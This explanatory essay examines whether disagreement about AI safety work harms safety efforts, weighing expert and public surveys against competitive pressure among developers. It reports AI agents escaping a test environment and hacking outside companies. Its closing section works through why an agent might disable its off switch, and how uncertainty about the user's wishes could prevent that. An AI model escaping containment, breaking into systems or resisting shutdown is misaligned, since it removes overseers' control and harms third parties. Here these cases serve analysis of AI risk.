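# Does disagreement over the value of AI safety work undermine efforts to make advanced AI safe?

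## What is in dispute, and how could the dispute matter?

AI safety work is research and practice aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Most of the argument about it concerns advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the more capable ones developers intend to build. Researchers, companies, governments and the public disagree about whether the work is worthwhile, and some people think this disagreement is itself an obstacle to safety.

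Much safety work is testing. Before a company releases a model, its staff or outside evaluators test whether it can, for example, break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists such evaluations among its priorities, along with ways to assess the risk that people lose control of a system. Other researchers work on interpretability, which *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) describes as the science of understanding what happens inside AI models. Developers also train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This training is part of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend.

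The word "mainly" in the definition matters, because a model that follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* likens AI development and safety work to building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing, and notes that some laboratories do both. Any count of the money or people in safety work therefore depends on what the person counting classes as safety work.

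Safety work covers harms of every size, from fraud to human extinction. The most heated dispute is over existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future.

### How the dispute grew

Before 2015 only a few specialists studied AI safety, and most of their colleagues were unimpressed. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scholarly society, convened a panel to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel was "overall skeptical", according to a passage quoted in computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). In 2015 academics argued about the subject on the sidelines of a conference on Google's campus. One group wanted to focus on present harms such as bias. The other replied that nobody should worry about a quarter-point difference in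 a mortgage rate when humanity's future was at stake. Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor who was there, recalled in Mint's *How Worried Should We Be About AI's Threat to Humanity?* that he almost expected a fistfight.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, brought the argument to the public. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind current systems, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Few company leaders signed a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, but TIME reported that many of them signed a statement on extinction risk that May. The governments at a summit in Bletchley, in the United Kingdom, commissioned a regular scientific review. More than 100 experts contributed to its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl.

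In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the United States government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary. They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took their warnings to the UN Security Council. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to create new global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

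In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 American elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). This is weak evidence of support for safety work, since a voter angry about a nearby data centre would have given the same answer.

The sides in this dispute have changed. In 2009, established scientists doubted there was anything to discuss. By 2026, the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, were saying publicly that the danger was real. The most powerful opposition then came from a government that objected mainly to the proposed remedies.

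### Four disputes under one name

People who argue about "AI safety" may be arguing about any of four questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

The most familiar dispute is over whether advanced AI is dangerous. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against superintelligence (AI far smarter than all humans), said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building it with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and worries more about centralised control of AI. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Mint that the discussion of existential risk was speculation with no science behind it.

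Whether work done now can reduce the danger is a separate matter, and Amodei shows how the two come apart. In the summer of 2023 he testified to Congress that AI could pose an existential danger. Yet he thought at the time that pausing development made little sense, as Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he had changed his mind, because newer models had become worth studying. His belief in the danger had been there throughout. What moved was his estimate of how much extra time would buy. (He objected to the pause only. He had been involved in work on AI's risks since 2016.)

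Some people hold a stronger version of the same combination. Yampolskiy uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can build safe AI, in theory or at least in practice. The title of a 2026 paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, expresses this kind of doubt. A sceptic in the more usual sense doubts that advanced AI poses a catastrophic danger or that safety work aimed at it is worthwhile, and may share only the conclusion with Yampolskiy's kind of sceptic.

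Safety work may not be worth doing even if it would succeed. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination in lending and hiring, have argued that companies and regulators should spend their limited resources on those harms first. Others object that slower development delays useful products, and TVW reports that some critics expect talk of doomsday to lead to rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. But people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe can still support safety work. An editorial in The Korea Times, *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), says extinction scenarios are far from an expert consensus, yet urges Congress to pay for interpretability, alignment and the testing of high-risk models.

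The remaining dispute is among people who all want safety work but disagree about which work to do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with specialists. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to it than expected, and found the field more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. Some safety researchers take jobs at frontier developers to make the next model safer. Others think delaying development offers the best chance of safety and regard those jobs as helping the wrong side. Advocates of delay also disagree with one another. A participant in the online discussion *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* complained that its two-sided framing left out the distinction between never building superintelligence and not building it until someone can do so safely.

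A survey that covers only people's views on the danger will therefore wrongly count the Korean editorialist as an opponent of safety work and the despairing "AI safety skeptic" as a supporter.

### From disagreement to harm

Yampolskiy gives a plain statement of the claim that disagreement does damage. Denial of climate change, he writes, caused dangerous delays in government action, and misplaced scepticism about AI likewise reduces the resources that go into making systems safe. He supports this with the analogy and does not measure the effect. Written out in full, the argument has three steps:

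1. There is substantial disagreement about whether AI safety work should be done.
2. This disagreement reduces the money or staff available for the work, cooperation between companies, or government action.
3. Those losses make advanced AI less safe than it would otherwise be.

Each step could be false while the others are true.

Good surveys could refute the first step by showing an expert consensus in favour of doing the work. Such a consensus requires agreement by a large majority of the people with relevant knowledge, not unanimity, so loud dissent from a small minority would not save the step. Yampolskiy's own paper describes a broad consensus, inside the safety community and beyond it, in favour of devoting the necessary resources to safety. A few lines later, it describes a vocal group of sceptics who threaten those resources. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the broader the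 consensus, the more influence the minority must have for the argument to work.

The second step consists of four claims, about money, staff, companies and governments, and it holds if any one of them is true. Evidence against it would be outcomes that didn't change when opinion did, for example if donors gave the same amount as experts grew more or less worried, or if companies still failed to cooperate after their leaders had come to agree. Legislators might also be held up by a different disagreement. In December 2026 members of Congress had yet to agree on whether federal rules should override those of the states, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and two people can disagree about that while both wanting strict rules. Disagreement over the value of safety work could even increase the resources for it,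 since a donor who thinks that others wrongly neglect a problem has an extra reason to give.

On the other side, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who helped organise the 2023 extinction statement, told Mint that the subject was taboo and that people who warned of existential risk expected mockery and damage to their job prospects. So disagreement does seem able to drive people away from safety work, but we cannot tell from one organiser's account how many took another job because of it.

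The third step fails if the missing work would have changed little, perhaps because the methods do not reduce dangerous behaviour, or because they give false assurance and companies release models sooner as a result. Any good the disagreement does, for example when a critic steers money away from a poor project, also has to be subtracted from the loss. The step also depends on which side is right. If LeCun is right about takeover, cutting research on it makes AI almost no less safe. The step is easier to defend for harms that have already begun, such as break-ins by AI agents, because the value of better testing and containment there does not depend on any view about extinction.

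### The rival explanation

The main rival explanation for why safety work might fall short is that competition and profit would hold it back even if everyone agreed it was needed. Companies would then face a coordination problem, in which each would do better if all acted together but has a reason not to act alone.

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose that two companies can each develop AI carefully or race. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it captures the market and gets 4, while its careful rival gets 1. Each company does better by racing, whether its rival is careful (4 against 3) or racing (2 against 1). Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. The careful work does not get done, even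 though neither company is a sceptic and they agree completely about the danger and the payoffs. The same reasoning applies to two countries.

People inside the industry describe their situation in roughly these terms. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In an essay that Lockwood excerpts, Amodei predicted that the intensity of the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of autonomous systems. Companies have an obvious motive for blaming the race, so agreement from a critic is useful evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants Amodei to have much less power, but he also thinks an unregulated race for market share and investment is likely to produce the worst outcomes.

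Some people dispute that the companies are trapped. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and results from the companies' own choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Competition can also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is describing his own strategy, so he is not a disinterested source. Still, if firms under the same commercial pressure did very different amounts of safety work, pressure alone could not explain the shortfall.

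If the companies whose leaders most doubt the danger also spend the least on safety, doubt could be causing the neglect, or profit could be causing both. According to Yampolskiy, people whose careers and stock options depend on unobstructed development find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. If profit is the cause, persuading them would do little to increase the safety budget, because the commercial reason for keeping it small would remain. Neglect might also prolong the disagreement, since a neglected field produces little evidence that could settle it. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related point by treating the lack of consensus as a sign of technical immaturity.

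Cases in which either opinions or incentives change while the other stays roughly the same are more informative. Leaders of the AI companies became more alarmed in the summer of 2026 while competition remained intense, so the companies' conduct afterwards is a test of the effect of opinion. The test is only partial, because the hacking incidents that alarmed them also raised the prospect of regulation, itself an incentive. A law requiring every company to run the same tests would be the opposite case, since it would change incentives while opinions, at first, stayed the same.

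The two explanations may also both be true. Competition could explain why no company acts alone, and disagreement could explain why no government makes the companies act together. In that case, disagreement would do most of its damage in legislatures and rather little inside the companies. Amodei concluded in the essay that Lockwood excerpts that legislation was the only solution to the pressure of the race, and legislation needs a majority. Basu (September 2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year".

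## How far do researchers and the public disagree about safety work?

The claim that disagreement makes AI less safe rests on the premise that people disagree substantially about whether to do safety work, which surveys can test. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the longest-running survey of researchers. It has questioned authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016, each time asking how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with today.

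| Wave | Respondents | Want safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 72% |

The first two percentages appear in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. AI Impacts gave the third when it summarised the 2023 wave, and Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reported the fourth. (In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) the figure for 2016 is 47%, which makes no difference to the trend.)

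### What the majority agreed to

For these figures, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines safety research broadly, as AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than at improving what they can do. Its examples include making machine-learning systems easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, and working out policies that maximise the public benefits of AI. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is silly but worries about software that discriminates against loan applicants can therefore consistently answer "more".

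Respondents also did not have to say whose budget should shrink to fund more safety research, and people tend to approve of more spending on worthy things when somebody else pays. The 72% is therefore good evidence that few researchers object to safety research, but weaker evidence that they would give anything up for it.

Researchers seem to have changed their minds before ChatGPT made the subject famous. Support had already reached 69% in the 2022 wave, which closed that August, months before ChatGPT's release. A different team surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that 68% wanted AI safety to have more priority. That team also described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. If the two questions are comparable, most of the shift happened between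 2016 and 2019.

The rise since 2022 is only three points, which could be due to chance. But respondents were comparing the amount of safety research they wanted with the current amount each time, and the field was growing. Someone who wanted more safety research in 2016, saw it increase, and wanted still more in 2024 would have given the same answer both times.

### Estimates of the danger

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on the latest survey wave. Researchers responded in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, so the answers predate the hacking incidents of summer 2026. According to Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too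 few staff from frontier developers, because their employers now publish less at those venues. This gap matters because these staff are the people closest to the most capable models.

The team asked respondents how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

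The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% about a year later, but opinion moved less than that suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents say 10% or higher. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents already gave an answer of 10% or higher in 2023, depending on the wording. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by about two percentage points, from 16.2%.

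The spread of the answers is more striking than either average. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) revisited the 2023 answers to compare them with those of language models. The middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%. Given the same question, some researchers put the danger at zero and others thought it more likely than not.

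Respondents to the latest wave were also divided about the pace of AI progress. Asked which global rate over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current speed and 34% slower, according to Portfolio. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

These figures can be combined. If 72% of researchers want more safety research and about 34% want slower progress, then even if every supporter of a slowdown also supports the research, another 38% want the research without the slowdown. More than half of the support for safety research therefore comes from people who don't want AI to slow down. (The calculation assumes that the people who answered one question resemble those who answered the other. AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so they should.)

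### Why only 3% name extinction as their main worry

A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only about 3% of the 3,718 people who wrote something named existential risk.

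O'Donovan and colleagues read all the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). One respondent they quote was not worried about a rogue superintelligence at all and feared what people would do with far stupider systems. The team concludes that most researchers regard AI as a "normal" technology, and offers the 3% as a corrective to the attention that speculative, long-term dangers get in AI safety.

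The 3% and the 72% are compatible because the two surveys asked different questions. A hypothetical researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% and also feel sure that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election. She would name the videos as her greatest worry, which puts her among the 97% in one survey. She would also say that society should do more research on reducing the risks of AI, perhaps with the videos in mind, which puts her among the 72% in the other.

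The answers to the AI Impacts survey follow the same order. In its latest wave, according to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said it of powerful AI with badly set goals. The results of the two surveys are much closer than the views of the two teams. People rarely choose powerful AI with the wrong goals when asked to name a single worry, but almost half say it deserves serious concern when they are given a list and can choose several.

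The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the coders drew their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Combined with existential risk, these would come to 12% at most, slightly above malicious use. Combining categories would enlarge other worries too. O'Donovan and colleagues note that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the answers are grouped, extinction is not the main concern of most researchers, and anyone who cites the AI Impacts figures to show that it is misreads them.

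### The argument between the two teams

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey because the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk and because, they think, asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They think the resulting numbers reveal little about the diversity or uncertainty of opinion in the field. Scientific American criticised the 2023 wave more bluntly, in an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

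Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her survey has stronger methods than the London survey. Its 2023 wave had a response rate of 15%, compared with 4% for the London survey. She adds that the London team did not make clear how it chose its population, reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and dropped a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

O'Donovan and colleagues and AI Impacts give different response rates for the same survey. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the questionnaire (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and the team analysed 4,260 (4.3%), leaving out incomplete questionnaires and people who had not ticked the consent form. O'Donovan and colleagues report the 7.6% figure, while AI Impacts uses the strictest count, 4.3%. All three rates are well below 15%, though the gap narrowed when AI Impacts' own rate fell to 10% in 2024.

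The London team answered the complaint about transparency in the 2026 version of its paper. It collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories since 2020 and wrote to a random selection. This population is broader than that of AI Impacts because it includes engineers who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, which may explain some of the difference in results. The team did less to address non-response bias. It paid nobody to take part, and it concedes that people who are interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

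Grace grants that researchers are not reliable forecasters of AI. She defends asking them for probabilities because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the answers show that this is false. She also argues that every policy on AI rests on guesses about the future, so it is better to know what informed people guess. This is a reasonable defence of collecting the numbers, but it does not answer the London team's better point that a probability does not reveal what a person considers most urgent.

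### The people who did not reply

Non-response bias occurs when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently from those who did.

Suppose a team invites 1,000 researchers to take a survey, 100 reply, and 72 of those want more safety research. Nobody knows what the other 900 think. For half of all 1,000 to want more, 428 of those 900, or about 48%, must agree, since 72 + 428 = 500. So most of the invited researchers want more safety research as long as support among those who didn't reply is less than about 24 percentage points lower than among those who did.

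If the 900 people who did not reply were as supportive as the 2016 respondents, at 49%, overall support would be 51%, a bare majority. If only 30% of them agreed, overall support would be 34%, and the headline result would be badly wrong. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on why people did not reply, and we can't tell that from the response rate alone.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme case of self-selection. Before an event at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend an event about AI risk are not typical, but self-selection does not explain the whole gap, because the wording and date of the questions also differed.

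AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem and to measure how much of it remained. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team wrote individually to every author it could reach, paid respondents about $50 and sent many reminders. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which suggests that the questions about extinction did not make many sceptics quit. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

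The team also compared people who replied with people who did not. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They were only about a tenth of the total, so their lower response rate could not have shifted the results far. People who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and those who replied gave higher estimates of the risk. Their lower response rate would have made the survey understate the profession's concern.

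Grace's team also checked whether fear of AI had motivated people to take the survey. They looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, since such people are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey out of fear of those machines. This group's median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject a great deal of thought, so committed safety researchers were too few to have produced that median on their own.

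This is strong evidence against the suspicion that worried people were more likely to answer the survey. It is weaker evidence against the commenter's concern that dismissive people stayed away, because none of these comparisons can identify people who thought the whole subject was nonsense and deleted the email. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which roughly 10% of non-respondents seemed to have declined because of their opinions, and she suspects the true share is lower.

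Suppose, in line with that guess, that 90 of the 900 researchers who didn't reply stayed away because they disapprove. If all 90 oppose more safety research and the other 810 think like the people who replied, then 583 of the 810 are in favour. Adding the 72 respondents in favour gives 655, or about 66% of everyone invited. The majority would disappear only if several times as many researchers stayed away because of their opinions as the informal poll suggests.

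These checks all concern the 2023 wave, when 15% replied, and most of them test the extinction estimates rather than the question about research priorities, so they may not apply to a wave with a 10% response rate. The trend gives some independent support, because a roughly constant bias would not explain why support rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, even if it made every figure too high. It seems likely that most published AI researchers want more safety research, and that the true share is somewhat below 72%.

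The London result is more exposed to the same problem because the analysis included only 4.3% of the people invited. The share of all invitees who would name existential risk could be much higher or lower than the 3% reported. Response rates are therefore not a reason to trust the London survey over the other one.

### Chosen panels and small polls

Some organisers choose experts instead of sampling a profession. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study with 272 experts from several countries. In a Delphi study, panellists typically answer the same questions in more than one round and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that this panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% if nobody introduces more safeguards.

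The panel's 10% is not comparable with the 10% in the AI Impacts survey. The panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a large cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Organisers also choose Delphi panellists for their expertise rather than at random from the field, so the panel's answers cannot show what share of AI researchers hold a view. Panellists see one another's answers, which tends to make their views converge. This helps a group reach a considered judgement but makes the method poorly suited to measuring how far a profession disagrees.

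Polls taken after the incidents of summer 2026 were small. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers online in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, and Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. The figures may reflect a real shift since December 2024, when 34% wanted slower progress, but the poll is too small to establish one.

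### The public

Members of the public are more pessimistic than researchers about AI as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues set their results beside a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Only 9% of the researchers thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, against 28% of the British public. The gap was wider on a starker question: 36% of the public did not think that AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, and fewer than 1% of researchers agreed. (The researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one, but the British researchers did not differ much from the rest.)

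The two groups were much closer on harms. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the public ticked the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social contact among researchers.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found a similar pattern in 2025. Portfolio reports that 56% of Pew's AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. O'Donovan and colleagues, who put the number of experts surveyed at 1,013, note that both groups still wanted more regulation. People can easily be optimistic about a technology and also want stricter rules for it.

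In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. Taken literally, these answers make the public far more alarmed than the researchers, half of whom put the risk at 10% or lower, but "somewhat likely" has no fixed meaning, and probably few respondents worked out a probability before choosing it.

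A later poll for Politico offered a finer scale of answers. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian account drawn from the news agency TASS, reports that 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. A further 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one and 15% a very small one, while 7% saw no threat. The poll took place in mid-September 2026, days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a widely reported warning about extinction. Even so, only 37% chose one of the two strongest answers, well below YouGov's 53%, since many people take a middle option when one is available.

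Wording and sponsorship matter even more when pollsters ask about policy. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for government action on the dangers of AI, reported in June 2026 that 78% of respondents supported mandatory standards and 14% preferred no regulation. The gap is too wide for a slanted question to explain fully, and Pew, which campaigns for neither side, found the same preference for more regulation. But respondents who favour "standards" may mean anything from a duty to publish test results to a licence for each new model.

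NDTV reports that in another poll by the same institute, 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development. That figure combines very different views, since it includes people who want a labelling rule and no slowdown as well as people who want every data centre closed. On a more specific question, 65% said that American companies should pace their development even if China does not agree to do the same. That is still a large majority for an option that many people in Washington regard as surrender. It may shrink once opponents describe the drawbacks, since poll respondents hear no counter-argument.

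The public is more afraid of AI than experts are, but not because it expects faster progress. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project that Portfolio describes, members of the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions.

### Where opinion is split

Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 were divided even on one of the basic arguments for alarm, the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems do nearly all research and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The argument seemed likely to be correct to 29% of respondents, about as likely as not to 21%, and unlikely to 50%. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was an even chance, so the later surveys did not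 settle the question either.

Scandinavian researchers disagree just as widely. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the replies. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance between 60% and 80%. Others thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group declined to give a number because too little is known.

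Many researchers, however, are both hopeful and fearful about advanced AI, so they don't divide neatly into two camps. In the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 41% were classed as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Public debates between a "doomer" and an enthusiast represent these researchers badly.

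These figures are least informative about the dispute over whether safety research would succeed. A respondent who wants more of it may expect it to work, or may think it probably won't but that someone should find out. Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can build safe AI, could give the same answer as an engineer who thinks the problem is nearly solved.

There is little sign of a serious split over whether society should do more safety work. In every survey since 2019 that asked researchers about priorities, between two-thirds and three-quarters of respondents said it should. The rest include people who would keep safety research at its present level, so not all of them oppose it. This is close to an expert consensus, but whether it is one depends on the views of the researchers who did not reply. The public favors regulation by a similar margin, which is not the same as supporting research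 but hardly suggests hostility to it.

People who want safety work disagree about which kind to do and whether it should include slowing AI development. Researchers split almost evenly into thirds on how fast AI should be developed. Their worries also vary widely. The most common, malicious use, accounts for about a tenth of the answers, and a programme to prevent deepfake fraud would do little to address the fear of a rogue superintelligence. Researchers agree more on the general direction. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also described by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing human-level AI directly, though people can share that priority and still disagree about every particular system.

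The harm argument's premise, that people disagree, is therefore true of the size of the danger and the pace of development, but mostly false of safety research itself. If disagreement does damage, it is more likely to affect decisions that depend on the size of the danger, such as whether to slow development, than decisions that only require researchers to agree that safety work deserves more support.

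## Why do informed people disagree?

Most AI researchers want more safety research, but their estimates of how likely the danger is range from zero to well over 50%. People who worry about extinction tend to suspect that sceptics have never been properly exposed to the main arguments, while sceptics tend to suspect that the worried spend too much time with people who agree with them. Two studies have tested these suspicions, and neither found much support for them. The arguments themselves leave plenty of room for informed people to disagree.

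### The objections and the best replies

A common objection is that dangerous systems are too distant to be worth preparing for. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether there could be an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system designs a better successor. Field, Douglas and Krueger note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet think hard limits or diminishing returns would prevent this process from quickly producing systems beyond human control.

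Two informed people can study the same AI systems and expect opposite outcomes because nobody knows how much each system will speed up research or how much harder each improvement will be to find. Suppose, for illustration, that the first system takes a year to design the second, and that each system does research 50% faster than the one before. If each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, each step takes a third longer than the previous one and progress slows. If each improvement is only 20% harder to find, each step takes 80% as long as the previous one, and in theory an endless series of steps would fit into five years.

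Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier developers, yet 20 of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The team had invited 182 people and found some of them through papers on this subject, so the 20 do not represent the profession. The best reply to the objection holds however fast AI advances. Even if dangerous systems are decades away, learning to control them may also take decades, and much safety work concerns systems that already exist.

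Other sceptics see AI as a tool that people can always switch off. Yann LeCun is probably the best-known researcher who expects people to stay in control. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe below 1%, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The standard reply is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish its task afterwards. Suppose an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so it would prefer to disable the switch even without any malice. Safety researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very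 different final goals tend to share subgoals, such as self-preservation and gaining resources.

This calculation assumes that the agent single-mindedly pursues its score and can foresee the shutdown, and people disagree about whether real models will work like that. A possible remedy is to make the agent unsure what its user wants. Suppose it thinks that finishing the task is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to her. If it disables the switch and carries on, the expected value is 0. If it leaves the switch alone and she stops it whenever the task is harmful, the expected value is 0.5, so the agent has a reason to keep the switch. Building this uncertainty into a real system is a problem for alignment research, so someone who relies on the off switch is relying partly on safety work.

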